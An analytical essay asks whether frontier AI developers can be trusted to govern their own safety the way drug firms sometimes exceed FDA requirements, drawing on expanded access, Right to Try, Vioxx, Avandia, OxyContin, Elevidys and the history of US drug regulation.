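# Can private firms be trusted with AI safety as drug firms are with drug safety?

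## The argument from drug safety, and how drugs and AI models reach the public

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. No such rule covers frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The firms that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set their own safety rules and judge for themselves whether they meet them, an arrangement called self-governance. One argument for trusting self-governance is that drug firms have at times been more cautious than the FDA.

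The FDA has had the power to block new drugs since 1938. A year earlier, a sulfa medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed over 100 Americans, most of them children, according to FEE's *Economists Against the FDA* (2000), an article hostile to the agency. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act then required firms to get a new drug approved as safe before selling it across state lines. The FDA had 180 days to respond, according to a passage by the economist Milton Friedman reprinted in American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA*.

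In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of a similar rule for AI, under which advanced models would be released only once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* attacks the remark at length. The administration soon backed away, and in July its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS reported in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

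### The argument and the people closest to it

In its strongest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Drug firms often go beyond what the regulator asks of them. They study a drug further, or give it up, when the rules would let them carry on.
2. They do so from self-interest. A harmful drug damages its maker's reputation, brings lawsuits and wastes the money already spent on developing it.
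3. AI developers have the same interests. They too have a name to lose, can face lawsuits and spend heavily on each product.
4. AI developers will therefore take care without a regulator's orders, and the state can leave AI safety largely to them.

The argument does not depend on firms' goodwill, and the delays caused by regulatory approval strengthen it. Out of Control cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. If firms are careful anyway, such delays bring little benefit.

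Jade Leung made a similar argument in a 2018 talk on AI governance, though without the comparison to drug firms. She argued that states are badly placed to lead in the early stages, because technology outruns legislation and governments lack technical expertise, while private AI labs have both the knowledge and the global reach. She assumed no motive for the labs beyond profit. In her view, a firm that ignores governance may later face costly rules, so it has reason to do in advance what a good regulator would want. It can also lose customers and staff when the public objects to its conduct, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently found, and it needs a stable world to trade in.

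The first of those motives works only while the firm expects the state to act, so a government promise never to regulate would weaken it. Leung also said that firms should lead but are not sufficient, that their incentives can diverge from the public's, and that outside bodies are often needed to monitor compliance. Her position stops well short of the conclusion above. Asked about companies that had responded differently to the same controversy, she said that some plausibly care a lot while others do not, and can get away with it.

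Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, took a similar view of the firms' behaviour in a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that if a model seemed likely to pose a risk of overthrowing the US government, he did not think OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Google would release it, and that they would probably call the government. He did not base this view on drug companies, and he thought the FDA was a poor comparison for AI. He also acknowledged that lawsuits are a weak protection against rare and extreme harms, since the damages could exceed what even the largest company is worth.

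Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who wants a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released their drug either if they had known what it would do. He wrongly said that it had injured over 100,000 babies in the United States. FEE puts the number at 10,000 children after the drug's release in Europe, and Friedman recorded that the FDA had kept it off the American market, except for limited amounts. The correction helps Tegmark's case because the firm sold the drug despite strong commercial reasons to avoid a disaster, while a regulator with the power to refuse it had not approved it.

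His reply also shows the weak point in Ball's prediction. Self-interest deters a firm from causing harms it foresees, but someone must first do the work of finding them. In the drug industry, much of that work is compulsory.

### How a drug reaches the US public

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, two Harvard researchers, use the term approval regulation for a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on. Their paper *An FDA for AI?* (2024) describes the sequence for drugs. A firm develops a molecule in the laboratory and tests it on animals. The FDA must then grant the drug Investigational New Drug status before the firm can study it in people. Human trials proceed in phases. Phase 1 checks for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases 2 and 3 examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA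 sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the firm does.

The firm then collects its trial results, manufacturing data and other records in a new drug application, a massive file on which the FDA bases its decision. The agency also reviews the proposed label, which carries information from the required experiments. After approval, the FDA can still order further studies (Phase 4), inspect factories, collect reports of harm, require a new warning or take the drug off the market.

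A physician with experience of clinical trials, who writes as mxschons, in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, gathered typical figures in 2024:

| Stage | Average length of one trial | Average number of trials | Typical cost of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1.6 years | 1.7 | $4 million |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 years | 2.0 | $13 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.8 years | 2.8 | $20 million |
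| Phase 4 (after approval) | not given | 3.2 | $20 million |

Laboratory and animal work takes about 31 months before human testing begins. Human testing then takes a total of 5.9 to 7.2 years for most drugs and 13.1 years for cancer drugs. Out of Control quotes an estimate from the US National Academies of Sciences that the full process, from discovery to registration, takes 10 to 15 years.

The cost per approved drug runs from under $1 billion to over $2 billion. For a drug at the lower end, mxschons assigns about $335 million to clinical trials, $225 million to work before them and $100 million to developing and running the manufacturing process. The remaining third, about $330 million, pays for candidates that the firm abandoned, mostly because they did not work or were not safe. Much of each figure is the cost of tying up money for a decade. The successful drug has to earn back the money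 spent on the abandoned ones, so the firm has a reason to drop a bad candidate early, but also a reason to hope that a doubtful one in late trials will pass.

### How an AI model reaches the public

An AI developer starts by training a model on huge quantities of data, and needs no permit comparable to the FDA's clearance for human trials to do so. mxschons estimates that training accounts for over 95% of the cost of bringing a model to market and safety testing for a low single-digit percentage, whereas drug firms spend 50 to 90% of their research budgets on safety and quality. The difference is probably large, but the comparison is imprecise. The drug figure includes failed candidates and trials that also test whether the drug works, while the AI figure relies on industry insiders and a rough estimate for ChatGPT.

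A developer's staff can use a new model before any customer does, a stage with no close parallel in medicine. A candidate drug stays in a laboratory until somebody takes it, while a model in internal use may already be writing the code for its successor. Outsiders see little of this stage. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audits for the same activity (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

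The next step is testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking. According to mxschons, three to ten specialists typically try to get the model to show the capability, then compare the result with what a person could do with a search engine. The developer chooses the tests and may invite outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit. The government has a body for such testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

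President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept pre-release review voluntary. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly says it cannot be read as a basis for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

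The firm therefore decides whether to release a model. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability. Hatheway saw this as an attempt to act responsibly, and also as a reminder that the public relies on the discretion of a few executives. In June Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with strict safeguards, and within days officials learned of a way to bypass some of them.

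According to Ball (2026) in *Leviathan Waking*, the government demanded that Anthropic take the model down, and when Anthropic did not, the government banned access for everyone who is not a US person. Anthropic could not check which users were US persons, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. Ball stresses that little about the episode is clear, including how serious the flaw was. The episode still shows that the US government can remove a model from the market after release, using a tool that Congress did not design for judging safety.

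When a drug firm modifies its product after release, it must run new studies to show that the old evidence still applies. An AI developer can alter a released model on its own judgement, and it will soon replace the model anyway. *Out of Control* puts the life of many models at 10 to 15 months. A House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require a government review before a model's first release and again after any substantial modification.

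### Three things that "private" can mean

People who propose private governance of AI may have different arrangements in mind. Under self-governance, the firm writes the rules, runs the tests and decides whether to release the product, which is roughly how frontier models reach the American public now. Under approval regulation, the system used for drugs, the firm still does most of the work. It designs the product, pays for the trials and assembles the evidence, but the state specifies what evidence it needs and decides whether the product can be sold.

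The remaining option is private auditing under public rules. Trahan, quoted in Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, wants the federal government to accredit private organisations to work inside the labs, assess their safety practices and call in public enforcers when a company falls short. A House bill of June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill also provides for independent evaluators, under the Commerce Department, but Truthout warns in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* that the labs might end up paying the evaluators' salaries.

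The distinction matters because the evidence in the first premise comes from firms under approval regulation, but the conclusion recommends self-governance. When a drug firm runs an extra study, it adds to trials the law already required. The FDA also partly shapes the firm's self-interest. Carpenter and Ezell reason that the regulator usually sets a higher standard for launch than the firm would, so firms test more. They add that a drug company makes more from its newest products than from its old ones, so even a profitable firm wants to look reliable to the agency that will judge its next drug. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that favours stronger regulation of AI, likewise argues that companies' incentives to comply are strongest before approval.

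In *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, Askell lists the market, liability law and regulation as the standard incentives to make safe products. She argues that where these are too weak, competition can push safety spending below the level that is best for society. The argument from drug safety assumes that firms would behave the same without regulation, with only the market and liability law as incentives.

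In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball imagines a country with a large drug industry and no FDA. One company chooses to restrict a cancer drug to selected patients because it is lethal at slightly too high a dose. The company later releases the drug without using the government's voluntary review. A few patients are hospitalized, the company defends the risk as normal for a new medicine, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. The story is an allegory of the Fable dispute, so it isn't evidence about real drug firms. It does show the difference between a firm being careful and other people having reason to trust it. The company was careful, but no one had agreed beforehand how much harm was acceptable or who would decide.

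A defender of the argument can point to firms that took care without an approval regime. In Friedman's passage, drug makers began safety tests before sale after seeing what they could lose in lawsuits, and before the 1938 Act required the tests. But they learned this from the elixir deaths, after the harm was done. Leung offered a case closer to AI. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening customers for malicious purposes, and a couple of years later the practice became US policy. As with a powerful model, the danger is that a buyer will use the product against others. But screening lets a company keep serving its honest customers, which is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back its most valuable product while rivals release theirs.

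Surgery is the broadest example. The essay *Surgery works well without the FDA* reports that the US death rate from complications of medical and surgical care fell by 39% between 1999 and 2009, even though no agency approves new operations the way the FDA approves drugs. It gives non-governmental checks part of the credit. Its author concedes that unnecessary deaths and bad actors remain. Also, a failed operation injures the patient who agreed to it, while the worst harms people fear from frontier AI would fall on those who never used the model.

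## Where drug firms have been more cautious than the regulator, and where less

There is evidence for and against the claim that drug firms often go beyond what the regulator asks. A firm is more cautious than the FDA when it holds back a drug or an application that the agency would have allowed. It is less cautious when it plays down evidence of harm or keeps selling a drug after the agency has asked it to stop. Firms have been both more and less cautious than the FDA, in one case with the same drug.

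### Unapproved drugs for seriously ill patients

Expanded access lets a patient with a serious illness and no other treatment take a drug that the FDA has not yet approved. This requires permission from the FDA and from an institutional review board, a committee that protects patients in medical research. The firm must also agree to supply the drug, and nobody can force it to.

In fiscal years 2012 to 2015 the FDA allowed 5,697 of the 5,753 requests for access to investigational drugs that it reviewed, or 99%, according to *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The agency typically answered emergency requests in less than a day. In fiscal years 2019 to 2023 it allowed 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests, also 99%, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner of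 the FDA, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse requests.

Lurie is probably right, but no one has the figures for a fair comparison, which would need the refusal rates of both firms and the FDA on the same set of requests. A doctor normally gets the firm's consent before applying to the FDA, so the agency has no record of requests the firm refuses. GAO found little information on how many requests firms turn down. The FDA's 99% approval rate also covers only requests that a firm has agreed to support, which are likely to be the better ones.

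For GAO's *Investigational Drugs* (2019), auditors read the websites of 29 manufacturers, too few to represent the industry, and found that 23 had published a policy on requests for investigational drugs. Of these, 19 said they would consider requests from individual patients and four said they would not. More than half of the manufacturers said they required a further step, such as FDA review, even after agreeing to a request.

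The harder question is why firms refuse. For the 2017 report, auditors asked nine manufacturers what they weigh. Some of the answers concerned the patient. One firm said that giving a drug with little safety data outside a controlled trial could make serious harm more likely. Other answers concerned the drug's path to market:

- Patients who can get the drug for certain may not join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.
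- Early in development a firm often makes only as much of the drug as its trials need.
- Handling requests takes staff and money, which small firms lack.
- A bad outcome in a very sick patient might count against the drug when the FDA reviews it.

A firm that refuses a patient expanded access to an unapproved drug in order to fill its trial may be acting in the interest of later patients, who depend on the trial to find out whether the drug works. The FDA's own rules also forbid expanded access that would interfere with trials. But a firm that refuses for this reason is protecting its evidence, and hasn't judged the drug too dangerous for the person asking.

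Drug firms' fear of a bad outcome is an unusual kind of caution, because they fear the FDA's response. Some manufacturers told GAO that one adverse event could lead the agency to halt their trials. FDA officials said they had used adverse event data in only a few approval decisions, and GAO found that the agency had explained this poorly. After the FDA clarified its guidance, seven of ten manufacturers said the new version was better.

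The timing of access fits both readings. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* (Puthumana, Miller and colleagues, 2018) covers 92 drugs that firms supplied through registered expanded access programmes and that the FDA later approved. Firms began 64 of the programmes within six months before or after applying for approval. The typical drug took about six and a half years to get from the start of human testing to approval, and patients could get it through expanded access for only the last ten months. The researchers saw this as a sensible balance between access and safety, since by then the firm had nearly all its evidence. By then, expanded access could also no longer draw patients away from most of the trials. The sample leaves out every drug that failed, so it can't show how often early access would have harmed someone.

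### An experiment in removing the regulator

Congress then passed the Right to Try Act of 2018, which lets patients with a life-threatening disease take an unapproved drug without permission from the FDA or a review board if they have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial and still be in active development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. The Act limits how the FDA can use these patients' outcomes and shields firms from liability for injuries.

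The new law removed the paperwork at the FDA, most of the risk that one patient's death would damage an application, and much of the risk of a lawsuit. If these had been the main reasons for refusing, firms should have started supplying far more drugs.

Few firms have supplied drugs under the Right to Try law. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. That is at most 21 different drugs, since the same drug could be listed in more than one period. The agency does not publish the number of patients. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the site that there had been a handful of reported cases.

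The best evidence that drug firms can be more cautious than the regulator is that Congress offered them a way round it and most did not take it. But caution may not have been their only reason. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a working group on early access at New York University, explained that a large company seeking approval has no incentive to avoid the agency that will decide on its drug. She also said that the FDA can use confidential results from clinical trials and other patients' treatment to require a safer treatment plan. Johnson & Johnson, which set up an outside ethics panel on early-access requests in 2015, gave much the same reason in its policy. Pfizer has also said that it supports FDA oversight.

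Low use of the Right to Try law reflects how few doctors tried to use it as well as what firms refused. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* cites a survey of 238 community cancer specialists in which 14% had tried to use Right to Try, compared with 46% who had tried to use expanded access.

The Act tested whether firms would give up an existing regulator that they would soon need, and large firms preferred to keep it. That reflects well on the firms' judgment, but it also makes it harder to argue that the regulator is unnecessary.

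### Drugs that firms give up

Drug firms also abandon many of their own products. In *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*, Hwang, Carpenter, Lauffenburger and colleagues (2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered their decisive trials between 1998 and 2008. By the end of 2015, the FDA had approved 230 of them, and regulators elsewhere had approved another 66. The remaining 344, or 54%, had failed. The researchers searched company filings, press releases and calls with investors for the reason each drug failed, and sorted the results by the size of the firm running the trial.

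| Main reason for failure | All failed drugs (344) | Firms with revenue under $1 billion (167) | Larger firms (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not work well enough | 195 (57%) | 87 (52%) | 108 (61%) |
| Safety | 59 (17%) | 18 (11%) | 41 (23%) |
| Commercial | 74 (22%) | 53 (32%) | 21 (12%) |
| Unknown | 16 (5%) | 9 (5%) | 7 (4%) |

Most of the abandoned drugs had no proven benefit or no commercial future. A firm that drops a useless drug helps patients, since the drug might have displaced a better one. But the firm gives up little, because the FDA requires proof that a drug works and would have rejected it.

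The 59 safety failures are closer to the restraint the argument describes. Ten of those drugs failed in testing because more patients were dying, and 18 because of serious effects such as cancer, stroke or sepsis. But for 21 others, the firm did not disclose the safety problem or further safety testing had been required. Hwang and colleagues did not separate the drugs that firms withdrew on their own from those that regulators refused, so the 59 cannot all be counted as voluntary decisions.

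Larger firms gave safety as the reason about twice as often as small ones. They may have had more reputation to protect, which would fit the argument. They may also have had the money to keep going until a safety problem appeared, while small firms ran out first. The gap in the commercial row makes the second explanation plausible.

One of the study's examples shows that the caution came from the kind of trial the FDA demands for approval. Elesclomol, a cancer drug, slowed the disease in a Phase 2 trial of patients with advanced melanoma who took it with an established treatment, so the firm had reason to believe in it. The firm needed the larger Phase 3 trial to learn that the drug did not meaningfully slow the disease, and the investigators halted the trial when more of the patients taking the drug died.

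For 28 of the 59 drugs that failed on safety, firms never published the results of the decisive trial in a peer-reviewed journal. Researchers elsewhere could then test a similar compound on new volunteers without knowing about the danger.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

On 8 September 2020 the chief executives of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines signed a joint pledge to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial that met the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

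The pledge was clearly a response to political pressure. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had told the *Financial Times* that he was open to authorising one before Phase 3 trials ended. The firms thus ruled out something that the head of the agency had said he might accept. Fear of lawsuits explains little of this, because federal law already protected the makers of Covid vaccines from most claims. Concern for their reputations explains more, since polls showed that many Americans distrusted a rushed vaccine, and widespread refusal would have hurt sales.

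Pfizer kept to the pledge that autumn. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, had said that the company might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. In mid-October he announced that Pfizer would not apply for authorisation before the third week of November, because the FDA had asked for a median of two months of safety follow-up after the last dose. After talks with the agency, Pfizer and BioNTech also dropped a plan to look at the results after 32 cases of Covid, and they had 94 cases when they announced success on 9 November.

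The vaccine makers' pledge to wait for results from large trials was easy to keep. The leading companies had already started those trials. All the main Western competitors signed together, so none lost ground to another by waiting. The pledge also adopted the regulators' own standard. The firms admirably sided with the FDA's career scientists against political pressure, but they could do so only because the agency had already worked out what a good vaccine trial looks like.

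### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful pivotal trials, which test whether a drug works, before approving a drug. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would become the normal requirement (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Under this change, firms can be more cautious than the FDA requires by still running a second trial.

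Requiring two trials guards against approving a drug because of a lucky result. A drug that does nothing still has about a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit in a single trial, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that it shows a benefit in two independent trials is about 6 in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). Prasad and Makary accept this calculation but argue that it fits a world in which firms test substances at random. They say firms now usually understand how a drug acts on the body, so other evidence can partly replace a second trial. The officials would still ask for two trials where the mechanism is unclear, where the trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome, or where it had some other weakness.

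A voluntary second trial raises a firm's risk of a setback even if its drug works. Suppose each trial has a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect, a common design target. One trial will then fail 10% of the time, and at least one of two will fail 19% of the time. The second trial also costs the firm between $30 million and $150 million, by the officials' estimate for a pivotal trial.

The record suggests that drug firms mostly run the trials the FDA requires. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to approve a drug on one trial with supporting evidence, and it did so more and more often. In 2020 more than half of the 49 new medicines reached the market on a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. One trial can still be a demanding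 test. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said that many of the large heart-disease trials he had worked on met the statistical standard for two trials (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

Some firms will probably continue to run two trials. An industry expert who spoke anonymously to Al-Faruque mentioned the danger to companies' reputations and finances if unsafe drugs reach the market, and the problem of selling in countries whose regulators do not follow the one-trial model. A second trial that a firm runs to satisfy a foreign regulator is not self-governance, but from the outside it would look the same as one that is. Trials that began after the announcement will also take years to finish.

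The policy is unsettled. Both officials have since left the FDA, and Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* explains that the agency's revised draft guidance makes one trial a routine route to approval but does not declare it the default. Firms therefore have to guess what individual reviewers will want, and a firm that runs two trials may only be guarding against a stricter reviewer.

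### Vioxx

The best-known case of a firm being less cautious than the regulator concerns Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. Merck hoped to show that it caused fewer stomach bleeds than older painkillers. In a trial called VIGOR, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older drug. Merck had the results in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

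Vioxx might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so its results alone could not show which explanation was right. Merck publicly favoured the second. That same month its head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an internal e-mail that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". The article on the trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, counted 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and omitted three late ones. The journal's editors publicly criticised the omission five years later. Merck had reported all 20 heart attacks to the FDA.

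In a 2004 *Lancet* paper, Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials of Vioxx and calculated that the data available by the end of 2000 already showed about 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack. Merck and the FDA did not agree on a stronger label until April 2002. Merck kept promoting the drug, which brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003.

Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004 because of a trial it had started to test whether the drug could prevent colon polyps. The trial, APPROVe, had 2,586 patients and this time compared Vioxx with a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the risk found in the trials to the number of people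 who had taken the drug, so the estimate depends heavily on which trial's risk they used.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 without an order from the FDA, and never brought it back, although an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that it could return to the market. The company was therefore stricter than the regulator's own advisers. But for four years before the withdrawal, Merck had presented a warning sign in the way that was best for sales, and the FDA, which had the same data by early 2001, was slow to intervene. A firm's caution helps patients much less after a placebo-controlled trial has removed all doubt than while the evidence is still open to argument.

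### Avandia

GSK's diabetes drug Avandia reached the American market in the same year as Vioxx. In a 2007 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that patients taking Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. They could do this because GSK had put its trial results online, as it had agreed to do in 2004 when it settled a lawsuit by New York State over a different drug.

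GSK's own pooled analysis had already shown a similar result, with about a 30% higher risk of heart problems caused by reduced blood flow. The company gave that analysis to the FDA in August 2006, but for nine months neither GSK nor the agency gave patients a clear warning. In 2010 the *New York Times* reported, from internal documents, that GSK's predecessor had finished a trial in 1999 in which Avandia looked worse for the heart than its main rival, and had not published it. The company replied that the trial had added nothing significant.

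The harm from Avandia is less certain than the harm from Vioxx. The FDA severely restricted Avandia in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after outside experts re-examined a large trial and found no more heart attacks than with standard diabetes drugs. GSK's defenders can fairly say that its doubts about the danger turned out to be reasonable.

Even so, GSK was not candid with the regulator. In 2012, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs, it pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data about Avandia to the FDA, which had the legal power to demand them. Self-governance depends on firms passing on data that may hurt them before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

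### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma's opioid painkiller OxyContin releases its dose slowly. When the FDA approved it in 1995, the label included a statement that this slow release "is believed to reduce" the drug's potential for abuse. Purdue had no trial showing that it did, and anyone who crushed the tablet could get the whole dose at once. Annual sales grew from under $50 million in 1996 to over $1 billion in 2000.

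In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, and paid about $600 million. It admitted that some of its supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other opioids. The conviction, the fine and the damage to its reputation did not stop the misconduct. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal crimes, for conduct that continued until 2017.

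The number of deaths due to OxyContin is hard to isolate, because many people who began with pills later died from heroin or fentanyl. Patients with a prescription could at least weigh the risk with a doctor, but many of the people OxyContin harmed had bought or taken pills meant for someone else. Of all the drug cases, this one most resembles the misuse of a powerful AI model by a person its developer never intended to serve, and it is the one in which self-interest protected the public least. The FDA also did badly, because it had allowed the label statement that Purdue's sales staff built on.

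### Elevidys

In July 2025 Sarepta Therapeutics openly refused an FDA request. The company sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in boys. The therapy costs $3.2 million per patient and brought in about $820 million in 2024. By June 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta had stopped shipping the drug for patients in that condition. The company then acknowledged a third death, of a man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus to carry its gene.

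On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company declined, saying it saw no new safety problem in patients who could still walk. Three days later, after some hospitals had stopped giving the treatment, it agreed to pause. Sarepta said it needed a good working relationship with the agency, which would also decide on the company's other drugs. On 28 July the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November it added its most serious warning to the label and limited the drug to patients who could walk.

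Sarepta had a reasonable argument on the evidence, and the FDA ended up close to the company's original position. The episode still counts against the idea that the drug industry errs on the side of safety. When three people were dead and the facts were unclear, the FDA wanted to stop sales and investigate, while Sarepta wanted to keep selling its main source of growth. Sarepta gave way because it would need the FDA's approval again.

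### The same firms behaving differently

Merck, which sold Vioxx, and GSK, which sold Avandia, both signed the vaccine pledge of 2020. They probably acted differently in these cases because their situations differed, not because some firms are responsible and others aren't.

One difference was how easily people could trace the harm. A dangerous Covid vaccine would have injured healthy people while the world's press was watching, and everyone would have known which company made it. A patient who dies after taking an unapproved drug is an identifiable person with a doctor and often a family that will talk to reporters. Vioxx mostly raised the number of heart attacks among middle-aged and older people, some of whom would have had one anyway, so no doctor could tell from a single patient whether the drug was the cause. The excess showed up only in large trials, and Merck ran the most important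 ones.

The other difference was that the drugs were already earning money. A firm that abandons a drug in testing gives up only a chance of future revenue, often a small one. Merck would have given up billions of dollars a year by withdrawing Vioxx in 2000, and Purdue's business depended heavily on OxyContin. Elevidys only partly fits this account, since the deaths were visible and Sarepta knew quickly that the drug was the likely cause. Even so, Sarepta had stopped supplying the group of patients in which the deaths occurred, and the only group it resisted cutting off was the one that still brought in revenue and had no known deaths.

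These famous cases are a skewed sample, because scandals make the news, while a firm that quietly strengthens a warning or shelves a doubtful drug usually does not. We can learn from them what kinds of conduct are possible and when each is more likely, but not how often drug firms are careful.

The FDA was also present in all of these episodes, and it may have influenced firms in two opposite ways. Fear of the agency made firms more careful, as when Sarepta backed down. But approval may also have made them less careful, because a firm can point to FDA approval when critics complain, and doctors who trust the agency may check less for themselves. An economist opposed to the FDA could argue that without it a company would have to earn trust on its own, and so would take more care. Evidence gathered under the FDA cannot show which effect is larger. The closest test is how drug firms behaved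 before they needed approval to sell.

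## How approval before sale changes what drug firms do

Until 1938 an American firm could sell a new medicine without testing it for safety or asking anyone's permission. It had a reputation to protect and customers who could sue, much as an AI developer has today. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government act against false claims, but only if it could prove deliberate fraud. *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences* (Waxman, 2003) describes the case of Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy. FDA staff traced its buyers and learned that many had died after giving up insulin for it. The agency took the maker to court and lost because it couldn't prove the fraud was deliberate. Waxman, a Democratic congressman who wrote several drug laws, was arguing against weakening them, but he documents his cases from congressional records.

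### From the elixir to the 1962 amendments

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections. The chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and that the firm then sent out 633 shipments. A few animal experiments would have shown that the mixture was poisonous, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

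When Massengill learned of the deaths, it sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking them to return the product, without saying that it could kill. It sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize the product because the word "elixir" implied alcohol, and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

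Massengill had a clear interest in not poisoning its customers, but no one there ran the test that would have prevented the poisonings.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths got it passed. The 1938 Act's new safety check was still fairly weak. The National Academies explain that a firm could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency found it unsafe, though the agency could extend the period to 180 days.

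In the autumn of 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had 60 days to respond and could refuse only by proving the drug unsafe, which she lacked the data to do, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. She replied that the application was incomplete and kept asking for better evidence. A Merrell executive pressed her with telephone calls, letters and visits, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Merrell did not yet know that the drug caused birth defects, and it regarded approval as a formality because the drug was already on sale in other countries.

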